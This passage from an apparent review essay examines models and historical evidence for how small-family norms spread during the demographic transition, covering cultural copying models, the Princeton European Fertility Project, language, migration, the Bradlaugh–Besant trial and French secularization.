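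The speed is less impressive, because Wodarz and colleagues chose the parameters to produce it. In the simpler model with rates of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, slow reproducers would need about a thousand years to grow from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths, even at a death rate of 0.01. Growing that much in 75 years would require a β of nearly 0.09. That is plausible for a population in which people often revise their views, but it would raise the death rate below which slow reproducers take over completely to 0.027. They would then have taken over even at the old death rate of 0.025, so the decline in mortality would not be needed to explain their spread.

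The simulation with settlements avoids this problem by giving slow reproducers a fifth of the fast type's birth rate. At the initial death rate, they could not replace themselves even in an empty settlement. Copying is also very fast, with β set to 25 times the fast type's birth rate. The model can reproduce a transition of roughly the right length, but with a much larger difference in family size than the one it is meant to explain, since English fertility fell from about five children to two.

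A final version drops the two fixed types and gives every person their own probability of having a child. People adopt an average of their neighbours' values and their own, but discount any neighbour's value that is higher than theirs. They also make small copying errors in both directions. At high death rates, the population's average probability rises to the maximum possible because families with more children outgrow the rest. At low death rates, it keeps falling until the population dies out. In a narrow range between the two, it fluctuates around a stable level, but only if people copy their neighbours rather than the whole population.

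Wodarz and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why fertility has fallen below replacement in many countries, and why young people in German-speaking countries reported an ideal family size of only about 1.7 children. In the model, copying need not stop at replacement level, because people compare themselves with their neighbours and not with that level. But the downward pressure is an assumption of the model. Each time people copy, they give less weight to larger families, and only the greater number of children in those families pushes the other way. Whether low fertility would last in real populations is a separate question.

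### Schooling as a trait that helps another trait spread

Other models concern education, which, like mortality, changed before birth rates fell. They treat it as a case of cultural niche construction, in which one learned trait changes how easily another can spread. *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size* (Ihara and Feldman, 2004) models a taste for schooling, which children learn from their parents, and a preference for a small family. As average education rises, children learn this preference less from their parents and more from other adults, such as teachers.

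In this model, as in Richerson and Boyd's argument, people with few children are better placed to win influential positions, so they make up more than their share of the adults who teach other people's children. A girl whose parents care only about her exam results may therefore spend years with adults who have smaller families than her parents' friends. Ihara and Feldman found that even a slight overrepresentation of people with small families among teachers could make small families spread, as long as education strongly increased learning from non-parents. The taste for schooling can spread without any advantage in births because parents are a little more likely to pass it on than not.

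*Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to the acceptance of contraception. Kendal, Ihara and Feldman circulated an early version under the same title as a working paper in 2005. In the model, children first learn from their parents whether to accept contraception, and some who reject it then change their minds after contact with their peers. Couples who both accept it have a fraction f fewer children than couples who both reject it, and the reduction for mixed couples is half as large.

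Three quantities govern the contact between peers. The basic rate at which acceptance passes from one to another is h. Education multiplies that rate by up to 1 + γ, reached when everyone has a taste for schooling. The strength of conformity is ψ, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes people slower to accept contraception while most of their peers reject it. If parents pass on acceptance and rejection equally faithfully, acceptance can spread from a few people in a highly educated population when

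(1 − f/2)·(1 + h(1 − ψ)(1 + γ)) > 1

The first bracket is the share of births early adopters keep. They lose only half of f because nearly all of them marry someone who rejects contraception. The second bracket is the factor by which peer contact multiplies their number each generation. So this again compares births lost with converts gained.

With h at 0.2, the largest loss of births that the trait can overcome is as follows:

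| Conformity ψ | Education has no effect (γ = 0) | Education doubles peer transmission (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 0.5 | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 1 | Cannot spread | Cannot spread |

Education can offset a good deal of conformity. In this example, doubling the rate of transmission exactly offsets a conformity of 0.5. But complete conformity stops the trait from spreading at any level of education, because people never adopt a practice that is too rare.

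Conformity also speeds up the spread of contraception once most people accept it. As a result, acceptance can stay near zero in one population but reach everyone in another that has the same parameters and starts with higher acceptance. Denton and colleagues suggest that where peer transmission is too weak, the media or institutional changes may have to promote contraception before it can spread to everyone. This fits the Brazilian evidence that television reduced births, although the effect was small.

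### Two explanations for why deaths fall first

In the model by Denton and colleagues, deaths also fall before births, but for a different reason than in the model by Wodarz and colleagues. Denton and colleagues assume that education improves child survival. In one simulation, half of all children die before adulthood when nobody has a taste for schooling, and only a tenth die when everybody does. Mortality falls as this taste spreads. Acceptance of contraception spreads later, when education is common enough for transmission to make up for the loss of births. If education has no effect on transmission, mortality falls in the same way but fertility stays high. If peer transmission is already strong enough without education, fertility starts to fall immediately.

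The two models would predict different results in a country that received vaccines and clean water from abroad while few of its children went to school. According to Wodarz and colleagues, lower mortality should itself help small families spread if people with small families are influential. In the education models, fertility should stay high until schooling expands or some other channel takes over the role of teachers. Lower mortality and wider schooling often arrive together, so these predictions are hard to compare. Parents who no longer expect to lose children may also have fewer births for that reason alone, a response that neither model includes.

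The education model's results also provide little evidence about the speed of events, though they are better evidence about the order. Denton and colleagues run the simulation with falling mortality for 330 generations, or more than 8,000 years at 25 years a generation, partly because their traits start out extremely rare.

### Connected groups and different ages

The models so far mostly treat a society as one population. Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman (2006), in *Cultural niche construction in a metapopulation*, extended the education model to a network of connected groups. According to Colleran's summary, a small-family preference that becomes established in a well-educated group can then spread to less educated neighbouring groups, which would have needed more schooling to adopt it on their own.

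This could explain why later transitions began in poorer countries than earlier ones did, a pattern that the demographers John Bongaarts and Susan Watkins reported in 1996. It could also explain very low fertility in middle-income countries such as Thailand and Colombia. But cheaper contraceptives and medicines reached those countries too, and would have let births and deaths fall at a lower income even without contact between people. The prediction becomes more distinctive if contact follows language or religion, because groups that share either one should then change at similar times even when their incomes differ. Colleran expects these ties to matter because they make people more likely to interact outside their own group.

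Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2013), in *The role of cultural transmission in human demographic change*, added age structure, so that births, deaths and learning can depend on age. In their model, a trait that lowers fertility produced a transition like the European one if it spread strongly enough, even though parents did not calculate how many children would suit them best. They also compared ways of learning a trait that raises fertility, as one may have spread when people took up farming. That trait could spread faster, and be more common in the long run, when people learned from peers and other adults than when they learned from parents alone. According to Colleran, the model also predicts that norms will not lower fertility where people have little opportunity to learn from their peers.

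In the version for Europe, the trait that lowers fertility also improves survival, which helps it spread because better survival partly makes up for having fewer births. Hygiene habits such as washing hands and boiling milk could plausibly spread through the same schools and magazines as contraception. But couples can adopt these habits without contraception, or the reverse, and much of the decline in mortality came from sewers and other public works that protected large families too. The model is therefore weaker evidence than the others that people will adopt a trait that only reduces their number of descendants.

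### Why low-fertility people would have more influence

Every model of a decline in births needs to give small families some advantage in transmission. Wodarz and colleagues assume that more people switch from fast to slow reproduction than from slow to fast. Ihara and Feldman assume that people with few children are more likely to become teachers. Denton and colleagues assume that people can learn from their peers to accept contraception but never to reject it. In real life, peers can also discourage contraception, as when a woman hears about a friend's side effects and decides against a method she had planned to use.

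Wodarz and colleagues justify their assumption much as Richerson and Boyd do, by arguing that people with fewer children can gain status. This is reasonable for a modern professional class. But before the transition, wealthier people usually had more children, so copying them would have favoured large families. In the equations β would then be negative, and slow reproducers could not spread at any death rate. In these models, a fall in mortality can start the decline only if some admired people already have small families.

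It is also unclear how much extra influence such people have. The 93 per cent in the grid model is illustrative, not a survey estimate, and Wodarz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand little about how success translates into influence. In the models, the difference in influence need not be large for the trait to spread, particularly if people copy often. This makes the cultural account more credible than if it required blind imitation of celebrities, but also hard to test, because a bias of a few per cent would be difficult to detect in real conversations.

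Colleran points out that people who use contraception do not always want few children, which is a separate problem for models of contraception. In sub-Saharan Africa, users often have more children than non-users. Couples may use contraception to space births while still planning a large family. A study that tracked only how many people used it could therefore find rapid social transmission even if fertility had not declined.

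The models also leave out differences in what people can afford. They show that birth rates could fall through copying without any change in the cost of children, but a rise in that cost could produce a similar curve. In all of these models, a couple becomes more likely to stop at two children as more of the people around them do, whereas cost by itself gives a couple the same reason to stop whether or not their neighbours have done so.

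## How small-family norms spread across Europe

If couples copy small families from one another, falling birth rates should spread through channels of contact, such as a shared language. Europe is a good place to test this because its regional records start early. Most of the research relies on one dataset, which Princeton University's Office of Population Research compiled in the 1960s and 1970s.

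### What the Princeton project measured

The Princeton European Fertility Project covers 775 regions in 25 countries between 1831 and 1970. The economists Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, describe it as still the most comprehensive source on European fertility in this period. Its main measure is the index of marital fertility, or Ig:

Ig = B / (M₁·G₁ + M₂·G₂ + …)

B is the number of births to married women in a year. Each M is the number of married women in one five-year age group, and the matching G is the birth rate of married Hutterite women of that age. The Hutterites do not limit births, so an index of 1 means married women are having about as many children as they can.

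Suppose a region has 1,000 wives in their late twenties and 1,000 in their late thirties. Hutterite wives have roughly 500 births a year per 1,000 at the younger age and 400 at the older one, so 900 births would give an index of 1. If the region's wives have 540 births, its index is 0.6.

The project's researchers concentrated on married women because Europeans before the transition had limited births mainly by marrying late or not at all. Ig largely excludes the effects of both, so a fall in Ig suggests that couples have changed what they do within marriage. The researchers thought most of these couples had begun to stop having children once they had the number they wanted.

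The start of each region's decline was dated to the first time Ig was 10 per cent below its earliest recorded level, so a region that began at 0.70 started its decline when Ig fell below 0.63. By this rule, decline began in 1899 on average. The earliest were 46 regions of France, and the last were parts of Spain and Ireland in the early 1940s. Average Ig fell from 0.66 in 1861–1890 to 0.34 in 1951–1970.

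### Why the Princeton researchers emphasized culture

In the Princeton European Fertility Project's data, some fairly poor regions started their fertility decline at the same time as England or earlier. This did not fit well with the common expectation among economists that fertility would fall as countries industrialized. Ansley Coale and Susan Watkins, who edited the project's 1986 summary volume, concluded with their colleagues that higher incomes and industry could not directly explain the decline. They argued that it had spread from France, mostly along cultural and linguistic lines.

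Spolaore and Wacziarg give two pairs of cities as examples. The people in each pair were about equally literate but spoke different languages.

| City | Traditional language | Literacy in 1880 | Start of decline | Average Ig, 1881–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liège | French | 59 per cent | 1875 | 0.50 |
| Bruges | Dutch | 61 per cent | 1905 | 0.80 |
| Barcelona | Catalan | 43 per cent | 1865 | 0.46 |
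| Bilbao | Basque | 46 per cent | 1925 | 0.71 |

Catalan and French both descend from Latin, while Basque is unrelated to either. Within France, marital fertility in two of the Breton-speaking départements of Brittany did not fall by a tenth until 1905.

In 1977 the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe made a more systematic comparison than these two hand-picked pairs, which prove little on their own. He matched 70 French-speaking villages in Belgium with neighbouring Dutch-speaking villages in similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average it began to fall there 20 years earlier. This is some of the best evidence in the literature because the villages were small and so closely matched.

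### What the critics objected to

Timothy Guinnane, Barbara Okun and James Trussell argued in 1994 that the project's dates for the start of fertility decline are less informative than they seem, because a regional average can hide a good deal of change. If a fifth of couples halve their births and the rest change nothing, the average falls by only 10 per cent, so a substantial minority could be limiting births well before the official start of the decline. That minority might be the educated or the urban, in which case economic conditions would have mattered from the beginning. Guinnane and his colleagues also doubted that a fall in Ig always meant that couples were stopping at a chosen number of children. Longer breastfeeding, for example, delays the next pregnancy and so lowers births at every family size.

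John Brown and Guinnane criticized the project's statistical methods in 2007. Many of the regions contained both towns and farmland, and averaging over them can easily hide a link between economic conditions and births.

Income has an ambiguous effect on fertility, because richer parents can afford more children but also lose more earnings when they stay home to raise them. Economists have therefore turned to schooling and child mortality. David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin reported in 2018 that a simple rational-choice model could account for 38 per cent of the variation in fertility across nineteenth-century France and over time. That is a large share for a model that leaves out culture, although more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

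These criticisms count more against the claim that economic conditions hardly mattered than against the claim that language mattered. They do not obviously explain why fertility fell first on the French-speaking side in nine village pairs out of ten.

### Measuring distance from French

Spolaore and Wacziarg set out to test the role of language across the whole continent while taking economic conditions into account. They begin with a model in which a couple chooses its number of children, f, up to a natural maximum, fₙ. The couple's choice is

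f* = the smaller of (b + σ)/c and fₙ

where b reflects the benefits of children, c reflects how quickly the costs rise with each child, and σ is the penalty for having fewer children than the maximum. The penalty could be the stigma of birth control or the difficulty of practising it.

Suppose c is 1 and a couple's natural maximum is eight children. If the penalty σ is 6 and b falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because children can no longer work, the couple still has eight, because the formula gives 11 before the change and 9 after it, both above the maximum. If σ then falls to 2, the couple has five, and any further fall in b immediately reduces births. So an economic change can make small families worthwhile decades before anyone has one, and the timing of the decline depends on when the penalty falls.

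In the model, the penalty for breaking the old large-family norm falls first in one society. Other couples abandon the norm once enough people socially close to them have, so societies more socially distant from the first one change later.

To measure closeness, the economists assigned each region its traditional language or dialect and located it on the family tree of languages. The branch leading to French has ten successive divisions. Italian shares the first four, so its distance from French is six. Distance from French could matter even if couples did not need to speak French to hear about small families, since peoples whose languages separated long ago have usually also grown apart in customs and trust, and have less contact with one another.

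This measure of linguistic distance is crude. English, Russian and Breton share only the first division with French, so all three are at distance nine, even though French people had far more contact with Bretons than with Russians. The measure mainly distinguishes the languages descended from Latin from each other and from all other languages.

Among regions of the same country, after adjustment for geography, each additional step in linguistic distance from French delayed the start of the fertility decline by about 2.2 years. The estimate rose to 3.9 years with added controls for literacy, urbanization, population density and distance to coal, but only 296 regions had enough data for that analysis. Dutch is eight or nine steps further from French than the speech of French-speaking Belgium, which implies a delay of roughly 18 to 20 years at the lower estimate, very close to what Lesthaeghe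 found in his villages. But the nine steps between French and English would account for a delay of only 20 to 35 years, and England's decline began about a century after France's.

The link between language and the level of marital fertility changed over time:

| Period | Regions | Standardized effect of distance from French on Ig |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1860 | 184 | 42 per cent |
| 1851–1880 | 531 | 55 per cent |
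| 1871–1900 | 659 | 50 per cent |
| 1891–1920 | 675 | 43 per cent |
| 1911–1940 | 766 | 25 per cent |
| 1931–1960 | 748 | 16 per cent |

An effect of 50 per cent means that marital fertility rises by half a standard deviation when distance from French rises by one standard deviation, or about three steps. In 1871–1900, half a standard deviation of marital fertility was about 0.06 on the index.

Spolaore and Wacziarg take the fading of the effect as a sign that language was a temporary barrier. If speakers of Germanic or Slavic languages had valued children more, the gap should have lasted, but every region in the data eventually adopted smaller families. This is a good argument against a permanent difference in values but weaker evidence for contact, because anything that delayed the decline in some regions would produce a gap that opens and later closes. If people further from French were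 also more devout, for example, the figures could look much the same.

### French or English, and the part left for economics

Linguistic distance from French predicted marital fertility in 1871–1900 better than distance from English did. The standardized effect was 52 per cent for French and 7 per cent for English, and the English figure could easily be due to chance. If industrialization had caused the fertility decline, distance from English should have been the better predictor, because industry spread from England.

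The difference between French and English is smaller for the date when the decline began. In one version of the analysis, a step away from English delayed the decline by 2.0 years, almost as much as the 2.3 years for a step away from French. But Europe's regions differ much less in their distance from English, so it explains little of the variation. Its effect also disappeared when the economists controlled for economic conditions. They also tried the languages of 22 other capital regions, and distance from French remained important in every case.

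Economic conditions mattered too. In 1871–1900, marital fertility was lower in regions with higher literacy, lower infant mortality, larger urban populations and higher population density. Each had a standardized effect of 11 to 13 per cent, compared with 36 to 62 per cent for linguistic distance from French. Apart from a modest link with infant mortality, these conditions were not associated with linguistic distance, so they probably do not fully explain its relationship with fertility.

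Literacy in 1880 is a rough measure of what a parent stood to gain by educating a child, and rough measures usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the results don't show that culture was four times as important as schooling. Infant mortality figures exist for only about 300 regions. When the economists included every control at once, they had 176 regions left, all in England and Wales, France and Germany.

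### New information or new approval

Other people can affect a couple's family size in two ways that these data do not separate: social learning and social influence. Economists use "social learning" here to mean acquiring information, whereas cultural evolutionists use it more broadly for copying in general. A couple might learn about a method of avoiding pregnancy or about the consequences of a small family, as when they notice that neighbours with three children eat better than neighbours with seven. Social influence works through approval and sanctions. A woman might have known about withdrawal since her wedding but use it only when she no longer fears what her mother-in-law and her priest would say.

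In principle, the spread of information and the easing of social disapproval should produce different patterns of adoption. A couple with the right information can act on it even if nobody else does, whereas a couple held back by disapproval will wait until enough other people have changed. In 2009 the economist Peyton Young worked out the adoption curves that different processes would produce. Under simple contagion, in which people adopt a practice merely on meeting someone who has it, adoption could not keep accelerating once half the population had adopted, and the rate at which the remaining people adopt could not rise as adopters became more common. Among European regions that rate did rise for some of the time. Spolaore and Wacziarg conclude that simple contagion cannot explain the pattern, but that social influence, social learning or both could. However, the evidence covers regions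 rather than individual couples, and a gradual spread of schooling could also produce an S-shaped curve.

Historical evidence is more helpful than the curve, and it makes it unlikely that ignorance of contraceptive methods was the main obstacle to smaller families. Most couples in the nineteenth century must have limited births by withdrawal or abstinence, which people had known about since ancient times. Condoms were expensive and used mainly in brothels. The earliest known mentions of condoms and vaginal sponges in this period are also English, not French, so if new methods had been decisive, fertility might have been expected to fall first in England. This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that couples learned about the consequences of limiting births.

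In Lesthaeghe's villages, Dutch-speaking couples near the language border lived close to French-speaking families that were getting smaller, so they could easily have seen that small families were possible. Yet they went on having large ones for about 20 years. Lesthaeghe reported that the two groups seldom intermarried and did not adopt each other's attitudes to fertility. The delay looks more like a lack of approval than a lack of information, although people who speak different languages would also find it hard to discuss something so private.

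### Migrants within France

Migration is a much more direct measure of contact between people than distance between languages, because a migrant has lived in two places and can tell people in one about the other. Daudin, Franck and Rapoport (2019), in *Can Internal Migration Foster the Convergence in Regional Fertility Rates*, studied migration within France, where birth rates in different départements became more alike in the second half of the nineteenth century. They estimated how many people had moved between each pair of départements in every decade from 1861 to 1911.

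Because people choose where to go, a département that sent many young people to Paris may have been modernizing anyway. The economists dealt with this problem by using the growth of the railways, which made some journeys much cheaper than others. If a new line increased migration between two places for reasons unrelated to births, any later change in births is more likely to result from the migration. They concluded that information carried by migrants could explain the convergence towards low birth rates, and that migrants to and from Paris were especially important.

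The weak point is the assumption that railways affected births only through migration. Trains also carried newspapers and goods, and they gave farming families new markets and jobs. Some of these changes could have made children more expensive.

The study can detect an effect of contact, but not what the migrants passed on. An earlier version, *The cultural diffusion of the fertility transition*, attributed the convergence to "low-fertility norms", whereas the published article emphasizes information. The figures fit both explanations. For example, a maid who came home from Paris could tell her sister how couples there avoided pregnancy, and her sister could also see that a respectable woman had only two children.

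### Migrants from the rest of Europe

Few French people emigrated, so they can't have carried the small-family norm abroad in large numbers. But the number of foreigners in France rose from 380,000 in 1851 to 1.13 million in 1891, and a large share eventually went home. *Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility* (Melki, Rapoport, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2024) examines whether these migrants influenced births in the places they had left.

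French censuses recorded migrants' countries but not their home regions, so the researchers estimated the regions from birthplaces in French naturalization records. If a third of the Italians who became French citizens in a decade came from Piedmont, for example, they assumed that a third of the Italians who had arrived two decades earlier did too. They based the 20-year lag on 98 complete files they read in the archives. They also had to assume how many migrants died or went home. Their migration figures are therefore estimates, although the results changed little when they varied these assumptions.

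Regions that sent more people to France went on to have lower marital fertility than other regions of the same country. The standardized effect was 20 per cent in 1871–1890 and shrank to 2 per cent by 1901–1920, when fertility was declining almost everywhere. Among 445 regions followed over time, births fell further in a region after it had sent an unusually large number of migrants. Later migration did not predict earlier fertility, though it would have if some lasting feature of a region had caused both migration and low fertility.

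Part of this has a simpler explanation. Many of the early migrants were men who came to France for seasonal work on farms or in sugar refineries, and their wives were less likely to become pregnant while they were away. Money sent home might also have changed what families could afford or wanted for their children.

Comparing migrants' destinations helps with this problem. In 1881 marital fertility was 0.27 in Lot-et-Garonne, in the southwest, and 0.82 in Finistère, in Brittany. Among regions that sent equally many migrants, fertility fell more in those whose migrants had gone to low-fertility parts of France. Husbands' absence cannot explain this difference, because they were away from home wherever they went. Higher wages might explain it, if low-fertility destinations such as Paris also paid better.

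Migration also had a much larger effect in regions where people spoke French (64 per cent) than in those whose languages were furthest from French (10 per cent), which again suggests that something passed through conversation. But distance from French had no significant effect of its own in this smaller sample of 373 regions, none of them in France. Melki and colleagues attribute this to the sample. Spolaore and Wacziarg had found that leaving out France made little difference to their results for marital fertility, so the language effect seems to depend on which other regions are included.

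Migrants who became French citizens tended to have fewer children if they lived in a part of France where fertility was low, though their fertility also reflected that of the region they came from. Learning that couples could limit births would not alone explain the differences within France, since migrants could have learned this almost anywhere in the country. The differences suggest that neighbours had some social influence on migrants, or that both faced the same rents and wages.

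### The Bradlaugh–Besant trial

In 1877 two British campaigners, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, deliberately challenged the obscenity laws by selling a cheap edition of a medical handbook on contraception. A jury found them guilty, but an appeal court later overturned the conviction. The case brought family planning into public discussion throughout the country, and English fertility started to fall at about the same time.

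*Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2023) argues that this timing was not a coincidence. Industry, wages and schooling in Britain had been changing for decades, and at different speeds in different places, so they should have produced a gradual and uneven decline in births. Beach and Hanlon show instead that births followed a common pattern in densely populated towns, rural areas and every region of England and Wales. It is difficult to think of an economic change that would have reached a mill town and a farming village at the same time.

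Something else could still have changed throughout Britain in 1877, so Beach and Hanlon looked at British-origin households in Canada, the United States and South Africa. These households read British news and kept in touch with British relatives, but their local economies were very different from Britain's and from one another's. Their non-British neighbours shared those economies but lacked the same ties to Britain. If the cause was cultural, fertility in the British-origin households should have changed along with Britain's, whereas an economic cause should have affected their neighbours too.

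Beach and Hanlon found that fertility among culturally British households in all three countries fell substantially relative to their neighbours' at about the same time as it fell in Britain. They account for lasting differences in birth rates between districts and for any steady trend each group was already following, and look for a break from that trend.

This is strong evidence that ties to Britain mattered, because it compares people who lived in the same places. It is much weaker evidence about the trial itself, because there was only one trial, and anything else that affected British people around the world in the late 1870s would have produced the same pattern. Beach and Hanlon seem to have become more cautious about the trial's role. They reported a causal relationship between the publicity and the decline in the first version of their study, *Censorship, Family Planning, and the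 Historical Fertility Transition* (2019), but call the trial a plausible catalyst in the published article.

The case also bears on whether the French example reached England. Bradlaugh and Besant cited French practice in their defence. *Endogenous fertility in pre transition England* mentions contraceptive sponges brought from France to London in 1818, but describes the evidence for direct cultural transmission between the two countries as speculative.

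The trial could have influenced couples by spreading information, since it advertised a book of contraceptive advice, or by making family limitation seem more acceptable. According to Beach and Hanlon, the argument in court was mostly about whether couples had any right to choose the size of their families, and only a little about techniques. A couple who already knew about withdrawal would have learned nothing new about how to avoid a birth, but they would have seen that respectable people were prepared to defend doing so in public. We can't tell from birth rates alone which effect mattered more. Comparing places where the handbook sold well with places where people had only read about the trial in the newspapers would help.

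## Secularization and the early decline in France

Ties of language and migration help explain how small families spread from France to other countries, but not why French couples were the first to have them. In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, the economist Guillaume Blanc (2023) argues that fertility fell first in France because the Catholic Church lost influence there unusually early. Blanc (2026) repeats this claim in a newer version of the paper.

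Secularization here means the loss of religious authority over belief and conduct, though historians also use the word for changes in the law. In September 1792, for example, the revolutionary government decreed the transfer of the registers of births, marriages and deaths from parish priests to municipal officers. *Revolutionary Secularization as Catholic Renewal* (Age of Revolutions, 2019) discusses this decree. Births had already been falling for about three decades, so the legal change cannot have started the decline.

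A loss of religious authority could reduce births in three ways:

- Couples feel free to use birth control that the Church forbids.
- Couples stop believing that a large family is a blessing or a duty, so they want fewer children.
- People look for respect and purpose outside religion, for example in a career or in politics, and have less time for a family.

If couples only needed permission, their reasons for wanting few children could still be entirely economic. The other two changes affect what people want.

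The clergy treated withdrawal, the main method of contraception couples had, as a sin, and after the Council of Trent (1545–63) they taught more insistently that marriage was for having children. By 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau was complaining that "nature gets cheated even in the villages". In UCLA Anderson Review, Romain Wacziarg speculates that rising hostility to the clergy undermined the Church's prohibition, and that libertine novels helped by spreading the idea that sex could be for pleasure.

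### Dating the decline with family trees

Eighteenth-century France was an unlikely place for a modern decline in births. In 1750 its literacy rate was half that of England and Wales, and its income per person took another century to reach England's 1750 level. About half of French children died before the age of five. Perrin (2021), in *On the Origins of the Demographic Transition: Rethinking the European Marriage Pattern*, finds the French case hard to reconcile with explanations that work elsewhere and looks for the origins of the decline in earlier changes in marriage.

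France had no modern census until 1851, so Blanc measured fertility with family trees posted on the genealogy website geni.com. These trees are biased because someone who traces a great-great-grandmother often leaves out her siblings, which makes her look like an only child. Blanc therefore kept a person only if at least one parent in the four preceding generations had more than one recorded child. This reduced the French sample from about 370,000 people to 31,553.

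In these family trees, fertility began to fall around 1760, and the average number of children dropped from about 4.5 to 3.5 within 40 years. English women were having almost six by then. The starting date is fairly secure, because earlier work on French villages put it in the 1770s. The size of the early fall is less certain, because older estimates don't drop to 3.5 children until around 1850.

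### Wills and the oath of 1791

No one surveyed religious belief in the eighteenth century, but wills provide some evidence of it. The historian Michel Vovelle studied wills from Provence, in the south-east. Around 1700, a typical will described the testator as a faithful Catholic and appealed to Christ and the saints. By the 1780s, most wills had only a single clause commending the soul to God in place of this. The share that opened in secular language rose from 13 per cent in the 1690s to more than 80 per cent just before the Revolution, mostly after the 1730s.

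Notaries usually drafted wills, so changes in their wording could partly reflect legal fashion. But people also asked for fewer perpetual masses for their souls, and their funeral candles became lighter on average. Masses and candles cost money, so these changes are harder to attribute to notaries. Historians have found a similar shift in parts of Paris and around Lyon and Grenoble, but a much smaller one in Brittany.

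The historian Timothy Tackett cautions that these people may have turned against the clergy without losing their Christian faith. Anticlericalism would be enough to make couples ignore a priest's views on withdrawal, but it would not by itself change how many children they wanted.

To measure secularization across the whole country, Blanc used the clergy's response to an oath. In 1790 the revolutionary government made the clergy civil servants and required them to swear loyalty to the state. Priests who refused were called refractory. Tackett had collected the choices that more than 50,000 parish clergy made in 1791, and argued that they reflected the attitudes of local people. Blanc takes a high share of refractory priests as a sign that the Church had kept its authority. The map of refusals closely resembles maps of churchgoing in the mid-twentieth century.

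### How large the differences were

Blanc first compared about 85 départements. He counted the transition as complete in the first year when marital fertility was no more than half the Hutterite level. Where the share of refractory priests was 10 percentage points higher, the transition came about ten years later. The table compares this association with those for other characteristics of a département. A positive figure means a later transition.

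| Characteristic | Standardized effect, taken alone | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refractory priests | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Linguistic distance from French | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Literacy | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| Population density | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Urbanization | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Only the figures for priests and the *Encyclopédie*, and the first figure for language, are statistically significant. Within France, Spolaore and Wacziarg's link between language and the timing of the fertility decline disappears once Blanc controls for religion, schooling and other regional differences. Religious devotion, rather than a language barrier, may therefore explain some of the delay in places such as Brittany.

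The effect of refractory priests was about twice as large where population density was one standard deviation above average. We would expect this if the Church had been holding back couples who already had reasons to want fewer children, such as scarce land. The result also fits Spolaore and Wacziarg's model of the penalty for small families.

Blanc found in the family trees that, after 1760, people born in a district where every priest refused the oath had about 0.8 more children than people born where every priest swore it, after adjusting for other characteristics. The difference came mainly from couples who stopped having children sooner. They did not space births more widely, and they married only slightly later than before.

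Blanc's difference of about one child is between places where none of the clergy took the oath and places where all of them did. It is as large as the whole French decline between 1760 and 1800, but only about half of the country's clergy took the oath. If, as Blanc assumes, none would have sworn before secularization, the country had moved only about halfway between those extremes. That would account for around 0.4 of the one-child decline, or up to 0.65 on his largest within-département estimate. Secularization could well be the biggest single cause, but these figures do not clearly support his claim that it accounts for most of the fall.

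### Three tests of the explanation

Some départements suffered far more than others from the Revolution, and some lost more of their records. Blanc therefore compared people born in the same département and observed in the same decade, but from districts with different shares of refractory priests. This comparison rules out explanations based on anything that affected a whole département at once. The estimated difference between districts at the two extremes rose to about 1.3 children.

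Blanc also checked whether the future refractory districts had always had larger families. Between 1680 and 1759 the estimated difference was 0.2 children and not statistically significant. He describes this as a null effect, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.1 children. It is therefore compatible with a difference as large as the later one. The better evidence is that the relationship became significantly stronger after 1760.

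Among 1,438 people whose parents had moved from another district, Blanc compared those who were born in the same place but whose parents came from different places. They grew up with the same local priests, laws and prices. Those whose parents came from a district where every priest had refused the clerical oath still had about 0.75 more children than those whose parents came from a district where every priest had taken it. This looks like vertical transmission, and it suggests that religion affected fertility through beliefs that migrants carried with them as well as through supervision by the local priest. But the sample is small, and the parents could also have passed on other things, such as poverty or a trade.

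### Did falling births weaken the Church?

Priests took the oath of loyalty to the state 30 years after births began to fall, so falling fertility could have weakened the Church rather than the other way around. A couple who practised withdrawal had a reason to avoid confession, where the priest might ask about it. Once enough couples stayed away, their priest may have found it easier to side with the state.

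The comparison before and after 1760 cannot rule out that small families caused secularization, because we would then also expect the oath to be unrelated to fertility before the decline and related to it afterwards. The migrant test cannot rule this out either, because parents from low-fertility districts could have passed on a preference for small families whatever had caused it. The wills are more helpful, since they became more secular from the 1730s, a generation before births fell. But the detailed series comes from Provence, and nobody has comparable evidence for other countries.

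The oath is also an imperfect measure of parishioners' views, because some priests had theological reasons to accept a Church independent of Rome and others may have wanted to keep their posts. The resemblance to twentieth-century churchgoing gives some support to the measure, but the conflict over the oath could itself have hardened local loyalties that then lasted.

Another concern is that people without descendants are less likely to appear in family trees, and that amateur genealogists may record large families more fully in some regions than in others. Blanc found that trends in the trees closely matched those in censuses and parish studies, including English records of much better quality. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Revolutionary Transition* when they compared geni.com data with families that historians had reconstructed from French parish registers.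 These checks make the national trend credible but are less informative about differences between devout and secular districts. Comparisons within départements should remove some of the regional bias.

### Why the Church lost authority

Blanc suggests that secularization began as a backlash against a Church that had a monopoly on faith and close ties to an absolute monarchy. In the 1750s, for instance, bishops denied the sacraments to people who could not prove they accepted the Pope's condemnation of Jansenism, a strict Catholic movement with wide popular support.

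In 1966, fewer people attended Easter services in areas where the militant Catholic League had been strong in 1590 and the king's salt tax had later been heavy. Attendance was higher where the League had been strong but the tax was light, as in Brittany. This is consistent with a backlash, but many other events between 1590 and 1966 could also have affected attendance, and Blanc offers the result only as a starting point for further research.

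### Equal inheritance after 1793

Gay and colleagues propose a much more economic explanation for part of the French decline. In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among all their children. This was already the practice in many regions, but in others a single child could inherit the farm. The social reformer Frédéric Le Play argued in the nineteenth century that the new law had destroyed large rural families.

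Suppose a family has 10 hectares and a household needs at least four to survive. If one child inherits, the parents can have six children without endangering the farm, and the other five can stay on as labourers. If all children inherit equally, the parents have a strong reason to stop at two, because two children would get five hectares each but three would get only 3.3, too little to support a household.

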